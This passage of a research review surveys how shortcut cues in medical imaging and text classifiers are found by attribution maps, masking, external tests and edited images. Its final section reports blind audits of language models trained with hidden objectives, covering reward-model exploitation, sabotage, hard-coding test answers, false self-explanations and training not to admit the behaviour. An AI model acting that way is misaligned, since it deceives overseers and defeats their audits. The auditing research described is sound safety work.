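| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Networks could predict 56 of the 58 features when the hospitals were mixed. With the hospitals kept apart, the score fell for 51 of these, and 20 were no longer detectable. Features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, generally held up well. Some of the large falls may be partly due to chance, since several of the mutations are rare. Separating the hospitals can also hide a real biological link if it occurs in only one hospital's patients.

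Howard and colleagues had more direct evidence for ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides with a majority of patients of African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides were more likely to misclassify Chicago's European patients as African. This would be expected if the networks were identifying the hospital from the look of its slides, though the comparison included only three European patients.

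To see what the hospital networks responded to, the researchers used UMAP, which plots slides close together if the network treats them as similar. For breast cancer, the slides formed a gradient from mostly blue-purple dye to mostly pink. This pattern is easy to see when comparing slides, but it would be hard to see on an attribution map of a single slide, because the dye covers the whole slide.

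### Tests on other machines

Researchers can run an external test without suspecting a particular cue, but a failure is hard to explain because a new hospital usually has different patients, equipment and labelling habits. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) separated some of these causes in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*. They trained a network to detect COVID-19, using 300 chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital, all taken with the same model of Fujifilm machine, and tested it on four sets of 94 images.

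| Test images | Fall in area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Same hospital, same machine | (starting point) |
| Second hospital, same model of machine | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.335 |

The network performed at chance level on images from the General Electric machine, which converts X-ray exposure into brightness by a different rule from the other two. When the researchers grouped the test images by the network's internal features, the groups matched the three makes of machine, not the presence of disease. The groups still matched the makes after the researchers cropped the images to exclude metal tokens.

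Grad-CAM maps had not revealed this. On Fujifilm images they highlighted the cloudy patches that COVID-19 causes in the lungs, and they stayed blank for people without the disease. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned the medical findings. The maps may well have been correct. All the training images came from one model of machine, with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, so the machine couldn't predict the diagnosis and wasn't a shortcut. The network could have used the right patches but recognised them only in the texture that a Fujifilm machine gives them. An external test detects both this kind of failure and shortcuts, but it doesn't show which one occurred.

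In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to check for two distributed cues, contrast and sharpness, before training a diagnostic model. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays in half and altered the sharpness of one half, so a network that learned to separate the halves could only be using sharpness. They trained another network for contrast in the same way. To qualify as a detector, a network had to score close to 0.5 on COVID-19 data they expected to be free of the cue and close to 1 after they added it.

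They then tested whether the detectors could separate infected from uninfected patients in several collections. In three collections assembled by medical professionals, the detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.56. In a later version of COVIDx, the collection behind COVID-Net, the sharpness detector scored 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81, although neither had learned anything about the disease.

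A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other collections. One trained on the data that the researchers had used to certify the detectors scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. These results establish that COVIDx contained a cue of the kind that maps are worst at showing, although the best-known model trained on it had passed an attribution audit. They don't prove that the COVIDx network relied on sharpness or contrast, because COVIDx contains other shortcuts too.

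### Covering the part that matters

Masking tests whether a model still works when the medically relevant part of the image is missing. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) prepared five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays. One was complete. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle around them, and two showed only the lungs, cut out in the same two ways. Blacking out a rectangle also hides the shape of the lungs, which blacking out along the outline would reveal. The researchers trained a separate network on each version and tested every network on all five.

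For effusion (fluid around the lungs), each network scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on images masked like its own training images. For pneumonia, the network that never saw the area inside the rectangle still scored at least 0.74. Predictions based only on patients' age, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using more than that information.

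Training a network on masked images shows only that the unmasked part of the picture contains a cue. Testing the network trained on complete images is better evidence of what a normal model does. For all five conditions in the study, that network did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. Black shapes are unfamiliar to such a network and could disrupt its predictions in either case, so the exact scores mean little, but a doctor would want the opposite order.

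Some of the remaining information was legitimate. An enlarged heart, for example, is still visible when only the lungs are missing. To check how much a person could see, the researchers gave a radiology resident images without the relevant region. The resident found two of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart.

Sourget and colleagues also made SHAP maps. In images with an enlarged heart, the maps highlighted pacemakers, a localized cue that is easy to name. In images without lungs, they highlighted places near the edge for no apparent reason. The researchers add that a map of one image may be unable to show a cue such as scanner noise.

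The second half of the study used 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly how much of the disc a central hollow called the cup takes up. The masking results for these photographs looked as they should.

| Images used for training and testing | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
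| Complete | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, in a rectangle | 0.64 |
| Disc blacked out along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc blacked out with a rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks needed the disc, as they should. SHAP maps highlighted it too, along with the border of the photograph, where the three cameras in the collection leave different traces. But disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and a network could use it without comparing the cup with the disc. To test this, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, and the score of the network trained on cut-out discs rose to 1.0.

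The experiment changed the cut-out and not the disc itself, so it doesn't prove that a network trained on complete photographs uses disc size. It does show why masking and attribution maps, which can establish that a network uses the disc, can't tell whether it uses the proper feature or the shortcut. Both lie in the same pixels.

### How these methods select what they find

Each method finds the cues it is suited to detect, so these cases, like the tags and rulers, are not a random sample of shortcuts.

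| Method | What the auditor must have beforehand | Cues it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute prediction | A suspected attribute, recorded for every image | Anything nobody thought to record |
| Balancing | Records of all the variables to match, and enough images to choose from | Unrecorded variables |
| Keeping hospitals apart | The source of each image | Cues that work the same way at every hospital |
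| External test | Labelled images from another source | Cues that also predict the label there |
| Masking | Knowledge of where the proper signs are | Cues in the same place as the proper signs |

Hospitals and scanners come up so often partly because image files routinely record them. A cue such as how a technician positions frail patients may be just as common, but few datasets record it. Only external tests and masking can reveal a shortcut that nobody has suspected, and neither identifies the cue behind it.

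The sample is also biased against attribution. If a map had revealed the hospital signatures first, they would now be among the well-known successes. Counting how often maps failed in cases that other methods solved would therefore exaggerate their overall failure rate, while relying on the horse tag exaggerates how often they succeed.

The tissue slides offer a way to avoid both biases. In the study by Howard and colleagues, networks could predict 56 features when the hospitals were mixed, but 20 of these were no longer detectable when the hospitals were kept apart. Someone could draw attribution maps for all 56 networks and ask pathologists who don't know these results which networks depend on the hospital. Their answers would give an estimate of both the sensitivity and the false alarm rate for shortcuts that arose naturally.

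## Attribution combined with clustering, concepts and edited images

Researchers who develop attribution methods largely accept that inspecting maps one at a time is a poor way to look for shortcuts. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes the work as laborious and says its success depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the field. The paper instead uses a program to sort the maps of a whole dataset into groups. Attribution can also score a network's internal features, which may separate cues that occupy the same pixels, such as colour and texture. If these workflows do what their developers intend, the well-known cases involving tags and rulers understate what attribution can find.

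### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

SpRAy, the method that exposed the aeroplane padding, required a person to read the number of groups off a list of eigenvalues for every class. That is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders and colleagues kept SpRAy's matrix of links between similar LRP maps and automated more of what follows:

1. Take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each has one entry per map, so together they give every map a short list of coordinates.
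2. Group the maps by these coordinates, several times over, with different numbers of groups.
3. Calculate a separability score, τ, which is high when the groups are compact and far apart, and average it over all the groupings.
4. Rank the classes by τ, and look at the pictures in the groups that stand apart.

Suppose four maps are linked in a row, 1–2–3–4. In the simplest version of the calculation, the smallest eigenvalue above zero is 0.59, and its eigenvector is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). Grouping the maps by sign puts 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other.

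The researchers tried the method on a planted cue that has no fixed location. For each of the ten handwritten digits, they coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a network. They then coloured all the test images to see how much each network relied on colour. Six networks had a high τ, and five of these fell below 30% accuracy on the coloured images. The sixth, for the digit 1, was much less confused by colour. The network for the digit 8 often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but its τ was close to zero. Across the ten networks, the method had one clear miss and one doubtful alarm, which is a fairly good result for such a cue. The researchers had an advantage because they knew to keep the scores for red, green and blue separate. People often add these scores together when they draw a map.

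On ImageNet, the researchers checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, τ predicted well which classes contained a likely shortcut. In the other two sets it did little better than chance, and some of the lowest-ranked classes also contained likely shortcuts. Unusually for an attribution audit, the researchers looked for cases their method had missed. However, they judged by eye what counted as a likely shortcut and did not test whether the network used it.

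They describe ten suspected cues in ImageNet:

- watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks, and two different watermarks on pictures of cartons
- a grey border around mountain bikes, and rounded corners on pictures of stoles
- the same computer-drawn laptop lid in many pictures
- a jigsaw pattern, and a coloured pattern on ocarinas
- mannequin heads above stoles, and men's upper bodies above swimming trunks

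All ten are visible marks, patterns or objects. The jigsaw pattern is a doubtful shortcut, since interlocking pieces define a jigsaw puzzle. The heads and bodies are closer to semantic cues, because they appear in different positions and poses. The swimming trunks class separated best when the researchers used attribution to an intermediate layer instead of pixels, which supports the claim that internal features extend what the method can detect. But the group showing bodies was only the third most distinct of 32. The first two contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, so a person had to decide which group was suspicious.

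The researchers tested six of the cues by adding each one to every validation picture. They compared a normally trained network with one trained on pictures that had the cue in many classes, which makes the cue useless as a shortcut. The second network did clearly better with the jigsaw pattern and one carton watermark, and slightly better with the mannequin heads. The garbage truck watermark, the other carton watermark and the rounded corners hardly affected either network.

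Those three cues may have helped the network recognise their own classes but been too weak to change its answer for other pictures, or they may have been false alarms. Sorting the maps into groups does not solve the problem from the watermark experiment with cats and dogs, where maps highlighted a logo whether or not the network relied on it. Such maps could form a neat group in either case.

A second kind of test produced larger effects but was partly circular. Anders and colleagues found the direction in the network's internal features that separates pictures with a cue from pictures without it. They added this direction to other pictures' features, which changed the predictions, and then removed the same direction. They acknowledge that this only works if the direction represents the cue, and they used attribution maps to check that it does.

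This test covered skin lesions and faces, but clustering did not reveal the cue in either dataset. People already knew that coloured plasters appeared only beside harmless moles in the skin collection. Adding the plaster direction in a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised the average probability of a harmless mole from 0.51 to 0.94.

For faces, the suspected cue was a shirt collar, which a network used to recognise men. The researchers picked the example pictures by hand. Removing the collar direction in a late layer corrected 8.4% of the network's errors on men and 3.1% of its errors on women, but it introduced new errors and lowered overall accuracy. The direction was also imprecise, because it captured uncovered ears too and the network's features for long hair could resemble those for a collar.

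### Attribution to internal features

Concept relevance propagation extends LRP from pixels to concepts. As Delzer and Bender explain, it uses the same backward pass but passes relevance only through selected channels, the feature detectors in a layer. Suppose a network that recognises smiles has an output of 10, and in one layer 3 points of relevance go to a channel that responds to mouths, 6 to one that responds to watermarks and 1 to the rest. Blocking all channels in that layer except the watermark channel produces a map whose scores sum to 6. The map shows where the watermark is and how much it contributed, even if it overlaps the mouth.

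The procedure does not name the channels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to, assuming it corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Delzer and Bender avoided naming the channels by using the scores for clustering. They wanted to label which images contained a known cue, because many methods for correcting shortcuts need such labels.

They tested five kinds of image. Four came in two versions of 1,000 images each. The cue appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other in the first version, and in 50% and 2% in the second. So each version had at least one combination of class and cue with only ten images. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was naturally imbalanced. The accuracy in the last column is the share of images in a group that belonged there.

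| Task | Cue | Versions with usable labels | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 | 81.8% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20.0% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 0 of 2 | No usable labels |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 1 of 2 | 64.5% |
| Maturity of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63.4% |

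The best labels were for background brightness, a cue spread across the image, and the worst usable ones were for a watermark in one corner. Only 6 of the 30 images in the worst watermark group belonged there. Clustering may therefore depend more on how simple and distinct a cue is than on how much of the picture it covers. However, the brightness images were artificial and very plain, and the method failed completely on gender, the most clearly semantic cue.

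An auditor might still notice the shortcut when the labels are poor, because labelling needs nearly every image in the right group, whereas discovery may need only one group that looks odd. But Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. They tried many layers and settings, and they usually had to draw the groups by hand on a plot because automatic grouping failed.

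The clustering also revealed two cues that Delzer and Bender were not looking for. One was a black bar across some tissue images, all from the same hospital and class. The other was background colour, a cue spread across the image, in the pictures of blond and dark-haired people. Defenders of the method hope for such finds, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for either cue and did not test whether the networks relied on them.

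Maps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily cluster well, while unclear maps of the squares did. So clustering can use information that people cannot read in a map. The auditor then has to identify the cue from the images in each group.

### Models that learn without task labels

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in models that learn without labels for a particular task. Other developers build classifiers on the features these models produce, so one flaw can spread to many products. Several of the researchers also helped develop SpRAy.

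These models have no class scores for an ordinary attribution map to explain, so the researchers used BiLRP. It explains why a model treats two images as similar by dividing the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. Suppose a model describes each of two X-rays with a 1 for its lungs and a 3 for its printed text, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The similarity is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and 9 of the 10 points come from the text.

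Their first model was PubMedCLIP, which had learned from medical images. They combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH with 535 from a public collection that included COVID-19 patients. A classifier built on the model's features had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly, but it wrongly identified COVID-19 in 40% of the people without it in the public collection. BiLRP showed that the model matched pairs of COVID-19 images by their text annotations. The maps located the cue without using records of where the images came from, but the researchers had deliberately recreated a kind of dataset already known to contain shortcuts.

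BiLRP showed that CLIP matched everyday photographs of garbage trucks by a logo, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched them by the truck itself. In pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people, a semantic cue that is still easy to see, and not to the fish.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the change | Change to the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% | A logo on every image |
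| SimCLR, types of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% | Only images with people, classes balanced |
| BarlowTwins, types of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% | Only images with people, classes balanced |

Photographs with people might be harder because the fish may be small or partly hidden. But a comparison model trained with labels was generally more stable, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

Kauffmann and colleagues also used attribution to find a cue that has no visible outline. They examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares a photograph x with photographs u_j of sound products:

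f(x) = softmin_j ‖x − u_j‖²

The detector's score is roughly the squared pixel difference between the image and the most similar defect-free product. Pixel maps highlighted the defects but also assigned some relevance to the background. To find out why, the researchers inserted a step that converts the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and back. This leaves the detector's output unchanged but allows LRP to score each frequency. Most of the unexplained relevance came from high frequencies, which represent very fine detail.

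They confirmed the effect by shrinking the photographs with a smoother method that removes fine detail. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

This is the best evidence in these studies that attribution can find a distributed cue, but the researchers had to choose to score frequencies, so the method could not find every possible cue. It is also unclear whether fine detail was a shortcut in the usual sense. Suppose a defective product scores 6 for its defect and 5 for fine detail, a sound one scores 1 and 5, and the detector flags totals above 8. Removing the fine detail lowers the totals from 11 and 6 to 6 and 1, so the detector misses the defect. A threshold of 4 would still separate the two products, because fine detail had added the same amount to both. Testing the detector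 with a new threshold would show how much of the drop occurred only because the old threshold was wrong for the smoother images.

Unlike most case reports, the study includes models that did not use a cue as well as models that did. But its BiLRP maps cover only selected pairs of images, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the method misses a shortcut.

### Editing the image instead of mapping it

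Counterfactual images, which are edited just enough to change a model's answer, can reveal a shortcut without an attribution map. For example, a classifier might switch from "not smiling" to "smiling" when a watermark becomes bolder and the mouth stays the same.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender and others introduced in 2023 and developed further in 2025, uses such edits to correct the classifier. A generative model changes each training picture until the classifier's answer changes. In the version that Delzer and Bender tested, the model made four edits per picture and steered each one away from features it had already changed. A teacher who knows the task then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier.

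The share of edits that the teacher accepts also roughly measures the problem. If the teacher accepts only 30 of 100 edits, most of them changed the classifier's answer without changing the correct answer.

Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others. The table includes one of them, which penalises a network for responding to the cue and needs labels showing which images contain it. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue so that rare combinations count as much as common ones.

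| Task and share of each class with the cue | Before correction | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, labels from clustering | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, 98% and 2% | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, 50% and 2% | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, 98% and 2% | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, 50% and 2% | 59.4 | 80.5 | No usable labels | 86.6 |
| Blond, 98% and 2% | 72.7 | 74.5 | No usable labels | 79.1 |
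| Blond, 50% and 2% | 76.2 | 78.6 | No usable labels | 87.2 |
| Cancer, 98% and 2% | 55.3 | 81.3 | No usable labels | 78.7 |
| Cancer, 50% and 2% | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles, natural imbalance | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

Edited images gave the best result of the five methods on six of the nine datasets. They also improved both blond-hair classifiers, where the cue was semantic and clustering had failed. Nobody had to name the cue, so the method could in principle correct an unknown shortcut.

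The method had an advantage, though, because the teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data and could already do the task without the shortcut. Both researchers had also worked on the method before comparing it with the others.

Delzer and Bender acknowledge other weaknesses in the comparison. Each rare combination usually had only two validation images, so choosing the best settings was partly luck. This may explain why the penalty sometimes did better with imperfect labels than with true ones. On the follicles, correction with the labels from clustering made the classifier worse. All the networks had the same design, and each experiment studied only one cue.

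Edited images failed on one of the cancer datasets, where average accuracy did not improve and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edits looked plausible, but the researchers lacked the pathology expertise to judge them, so edited tissue images can be as hard to interpret as attribution maps.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, tested whether chest X-ray models that diagnose many diseases at once treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. Their tool edits a healthy patient's X-ray to add a disease specified in a written prompt. They then checked whether the model also raised its estimates for other diseases.

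A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 745 of 800 edited X-rays (93%) realistic. The tool added six of the eight diseases in 89% to 99% of attempts. It was less reliable with emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers left these out of the later tests.

All four models changed their estimates for diseases the researchers had not asked the tool to add. In one, ElixrB, estimates for pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. The most resistant model, Ark+, still raised its estimates for every other disease by 20 to 58 points after the tool added a lung mass. The researchers found this problem by editing the images, and used saliency maps only to check one model. The maps highlighted the added disease instead of the area where the other disease would normally appear.

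Ordinary heatmap audits might miss a shortcut based on another disease, because that disease is a semantic cue that could easily look appropriate on a map. But the researchers chose the list of diseases in advance, and their edits sometimes added findings they hadn't requested. When they prompted for edema, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images. With the other prompts, an unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50%. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images may therefore have been right.

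Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also contain changes that people cannot see. Because they compared edited X-rays with untouched originals, a model might have responded to traces of the editing tool. Passing an X-ray through the tool without adding a disease would help to separate the effect of the tool from that of the disease. They counted the edits that failed, but they had no models with a known shortcut of this kind, so the study cannot show how many such shortcuts the method would miss.

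The researchers then trained a model on real and edited X-rays together. On NIH images, its area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for edema and 0.92 for hernia, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for an existing model trained only on real X-rays from the same collection. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the new model did better than the existing one on five of the six diseases and slightly worse on lung masses. It relied much less on other diseases, but it tended to lower its estimate for one disease when the X-ray showed another, having learned from edits that each added only one disease.

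## Shortcuts in text and blind audits of language models

An attribution map of a text gives each word a score, which software usually displays as a coloured highlight. This works well when the shortcut is a single word, but a shortcut can also be the order of two words, the topic of the text or the writer's style. When it is the topic or style, the highlights fall on whichever words carry it, and the reader has to work out what those words have in common.

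Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and most horror film reviews in its training data were negative. It adds up a weight for each word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. One review reads "Superb: terrifying, relentless, bleak and gruesome."

| Word | superb | terrifying | relentless | bleak | gruesome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

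The classifier wrongly labels this review negative. The four words that count against the film also appear in many real complaints, so each highlight looks legitimate. The shortcut is the genre, but the word "horror" isn't in the review, and none of the highlighted words names the genre. Deleting one word wouldn't expose the shortcut, because the total stays at −1 whichever of the four the auditor removes. An auditor who already suspected the genre could compare how often the classifier mislabels favourable reviews of horror films and of other films.

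### Shortcuts made of words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods on the kind of shortcut that highlights suit best. They planted made-up words in short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments, where the task was to recognise toxic ones. They used three types of shortcut:

- Single word: one made-up word indicates the first label and another indicates the second.
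- Word in context: the same two words indicate the label only when a third made-up word is also present.
- Ordered pair: both words are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The combinations imitate a natural shortcut. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which the number 3 alone doesn't indicate the label.

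The researchers trained an LSTM, an older design that reads a text in sequence, and BERT, an early transformer, the design behind today's language models. On new texts containing the shortcut, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so the planted words must have determined the answers.

For a shortcut of n words, precision is the share of a method's n top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. If a method ranks the two words of a shortcut first and tenth, its precision is 0.5. The results for full-length film reviews are below. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word.

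| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

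For ordered pairs, the plain gradient was the best method on BERT and the worst on the LSTM. The ranking also changed with the task. On the LSTM, the gradient always found the single word in film reviews but found it only 37% of the time in Wikipedia comments, where gradient × input always found it.

Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A word's gradient is a list of numbers, which the auditor has to combine into one score. On BERT, treating the list as a vector and using its length as the score gave a precision of 0.99 for single-word shortcuts, while averaging the numbers gave about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why another group, working at the same time, found single-word shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

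They recommend planting a shortcut of the suspected type and choosing the method that reveals it, much like the "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues proposed for images. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would have to guess its type first.

Even perfect precision does not always reveal the shortcut. When the shortcut is an ordered pair, the gradient highlights the same two words in texts with opposite labels, and the reader has to notice that only their order differs. The researchers left out more abstract shortcuts, such as grammatical patterns, partly because they doubted that anyone could spot one from a dozen highlights. The high scores therefore apply to cues that a person can point to, as with the tags and rulers. Each score also comes from a single training run.

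### Artifacts that a simple baseline exposed

Some of the best-known shortcuts in text were found without attribution. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning it might be true. Crowd workers had created the data by writing one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

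The researchers trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34% on the SNLI collection and 35% on MultiNLI. It scored 67% on SNLI and 52% to 54% on the two MultiNLI test sets, so the hypotheses must have contained clues to their labels.

To find the clues, the researchers measured how strongly each word was associated with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

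PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses, a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, and 0.9% of hypotheses are contradictions that contain the word. The ratio inside the brackets is 0.009 / (0.01 × 0.333) ≈ 2.7, so the word and the label occur together 2.7 times as often as they would by chance.

Negations such as "nobody" were associated with contradictions, and "outdoors" and "animal" with hypotheses that follow from the premise. The instructions paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors," which may have encouraged workers to use those two words.

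"Sleeping" was associated with contradictions because it contradicts almost any activity. If the premise describes running dogs and the hypothesis describes sleeping ones, a map that highlights "sleeping" looks right whether the model compared the two sentences or only learned that "sleeping" usually means "contradiction". Hiding the premise could distinguish between these explanations.

Sentence length was another clue to the label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and a similar share of those with five words or fewer followed from the premise. Length is a property of the whole sentence, so highlighting individual words can't show that a model relies on it.

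To test whether models that read both sentences relied on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into those the baseline got right and those it got wrong. In SNLI, the best of three such models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that these models rely heavily on the clues. The drop fits that explanation, but the examples without an easy clue may also be harder for other reasons.

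Other researchers found the problem in other datasets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the test to ten datasets and recommended it for all new ones. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reported similar clues in data written by language models.

An auditor can run this baseline without suspecting any particular word, but has to know which part of the input should not be enough on its own to predict the label. The baseline also can't detect clues that depend on both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found one such clue in SNLI by counting words. Of the hypotheses that follow from the premise, 8.8% use only words from it, compared with 0.2% of the others.

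### Blind audits

In a blind audit of a language model, one team trains a hidden objective or habit into the model, and other people or programs try to find it without knowing what it is. Many of these habits are not shortcuts, because they don't help the model do a task, but the auditors face a similar problem in having to identify an unknown influence on the output. The organisers can also count how often the auditors fail.

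Marks and others ran a prominent blind audit in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in how its training rewarded answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) says the task was to find 52 biases in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and notes that some teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours. With four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%, and all four examined the same model.

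An AI agent later won the same challenge 42% of the time, as its developers report in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. According to a summary by DAIR.AI Academy, a teaching site, the agent reached 42% only by pooling several runs and succeeded in 13% of single runs.

AuditBench covers far more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in four versions each, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to admit its behaviour when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, a generous standard. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded with some of these tools.

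| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many generated beginnings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

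The three best tools prompted the model in unusual ways. Five tools that read or altered its internal activity gave mixed results. They helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With similar models trained on example conversations, average success rose from 33.5% to 34.4%. With models given the stronger training, the internal tools lowered success by almost four percentage points.

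Gururangan and colleagues had searched the training data directly. None of the tools did this, but some got the model to reproduce parts of the data. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and none of the internal tools helped. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

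For a model that opposed AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into labelled features, raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Two of the prompting tools reached 15. In another model, which cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator didn't recognise the clue and kept asking general questions about coding.

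AuditBench's tools include no attribution method, so its success rates can't be used as sensitivities for attribution maps. But the programming case shows that a tool can point to the right area without leading the auditor to the answer, as a highlighted heart on an X-ray might.

Counting misses also requires a model that has the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the one in the main experiment. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Seven passed. If an auditor had found the behaviour in five of those seven and in none of the others, the success rate would be 38% across all 13 models but 71% across the seven that passed.

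Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the main experiment could not measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a blind audit that also included the model before any behaviour was planted. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that it had none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work and two that it had not. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. The auditor read some of these and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if the auditor knew there were three saboteurs.

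The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging hid those flags. The human auditor found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The sabotage was open, and the test involved one auditor and five models, so the perfect result is weak evidence that an auditor would catch subtler behaviour.

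### Attribution against questioning the model

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested attribution directly in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts, such as its price, colour and brand. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining it.

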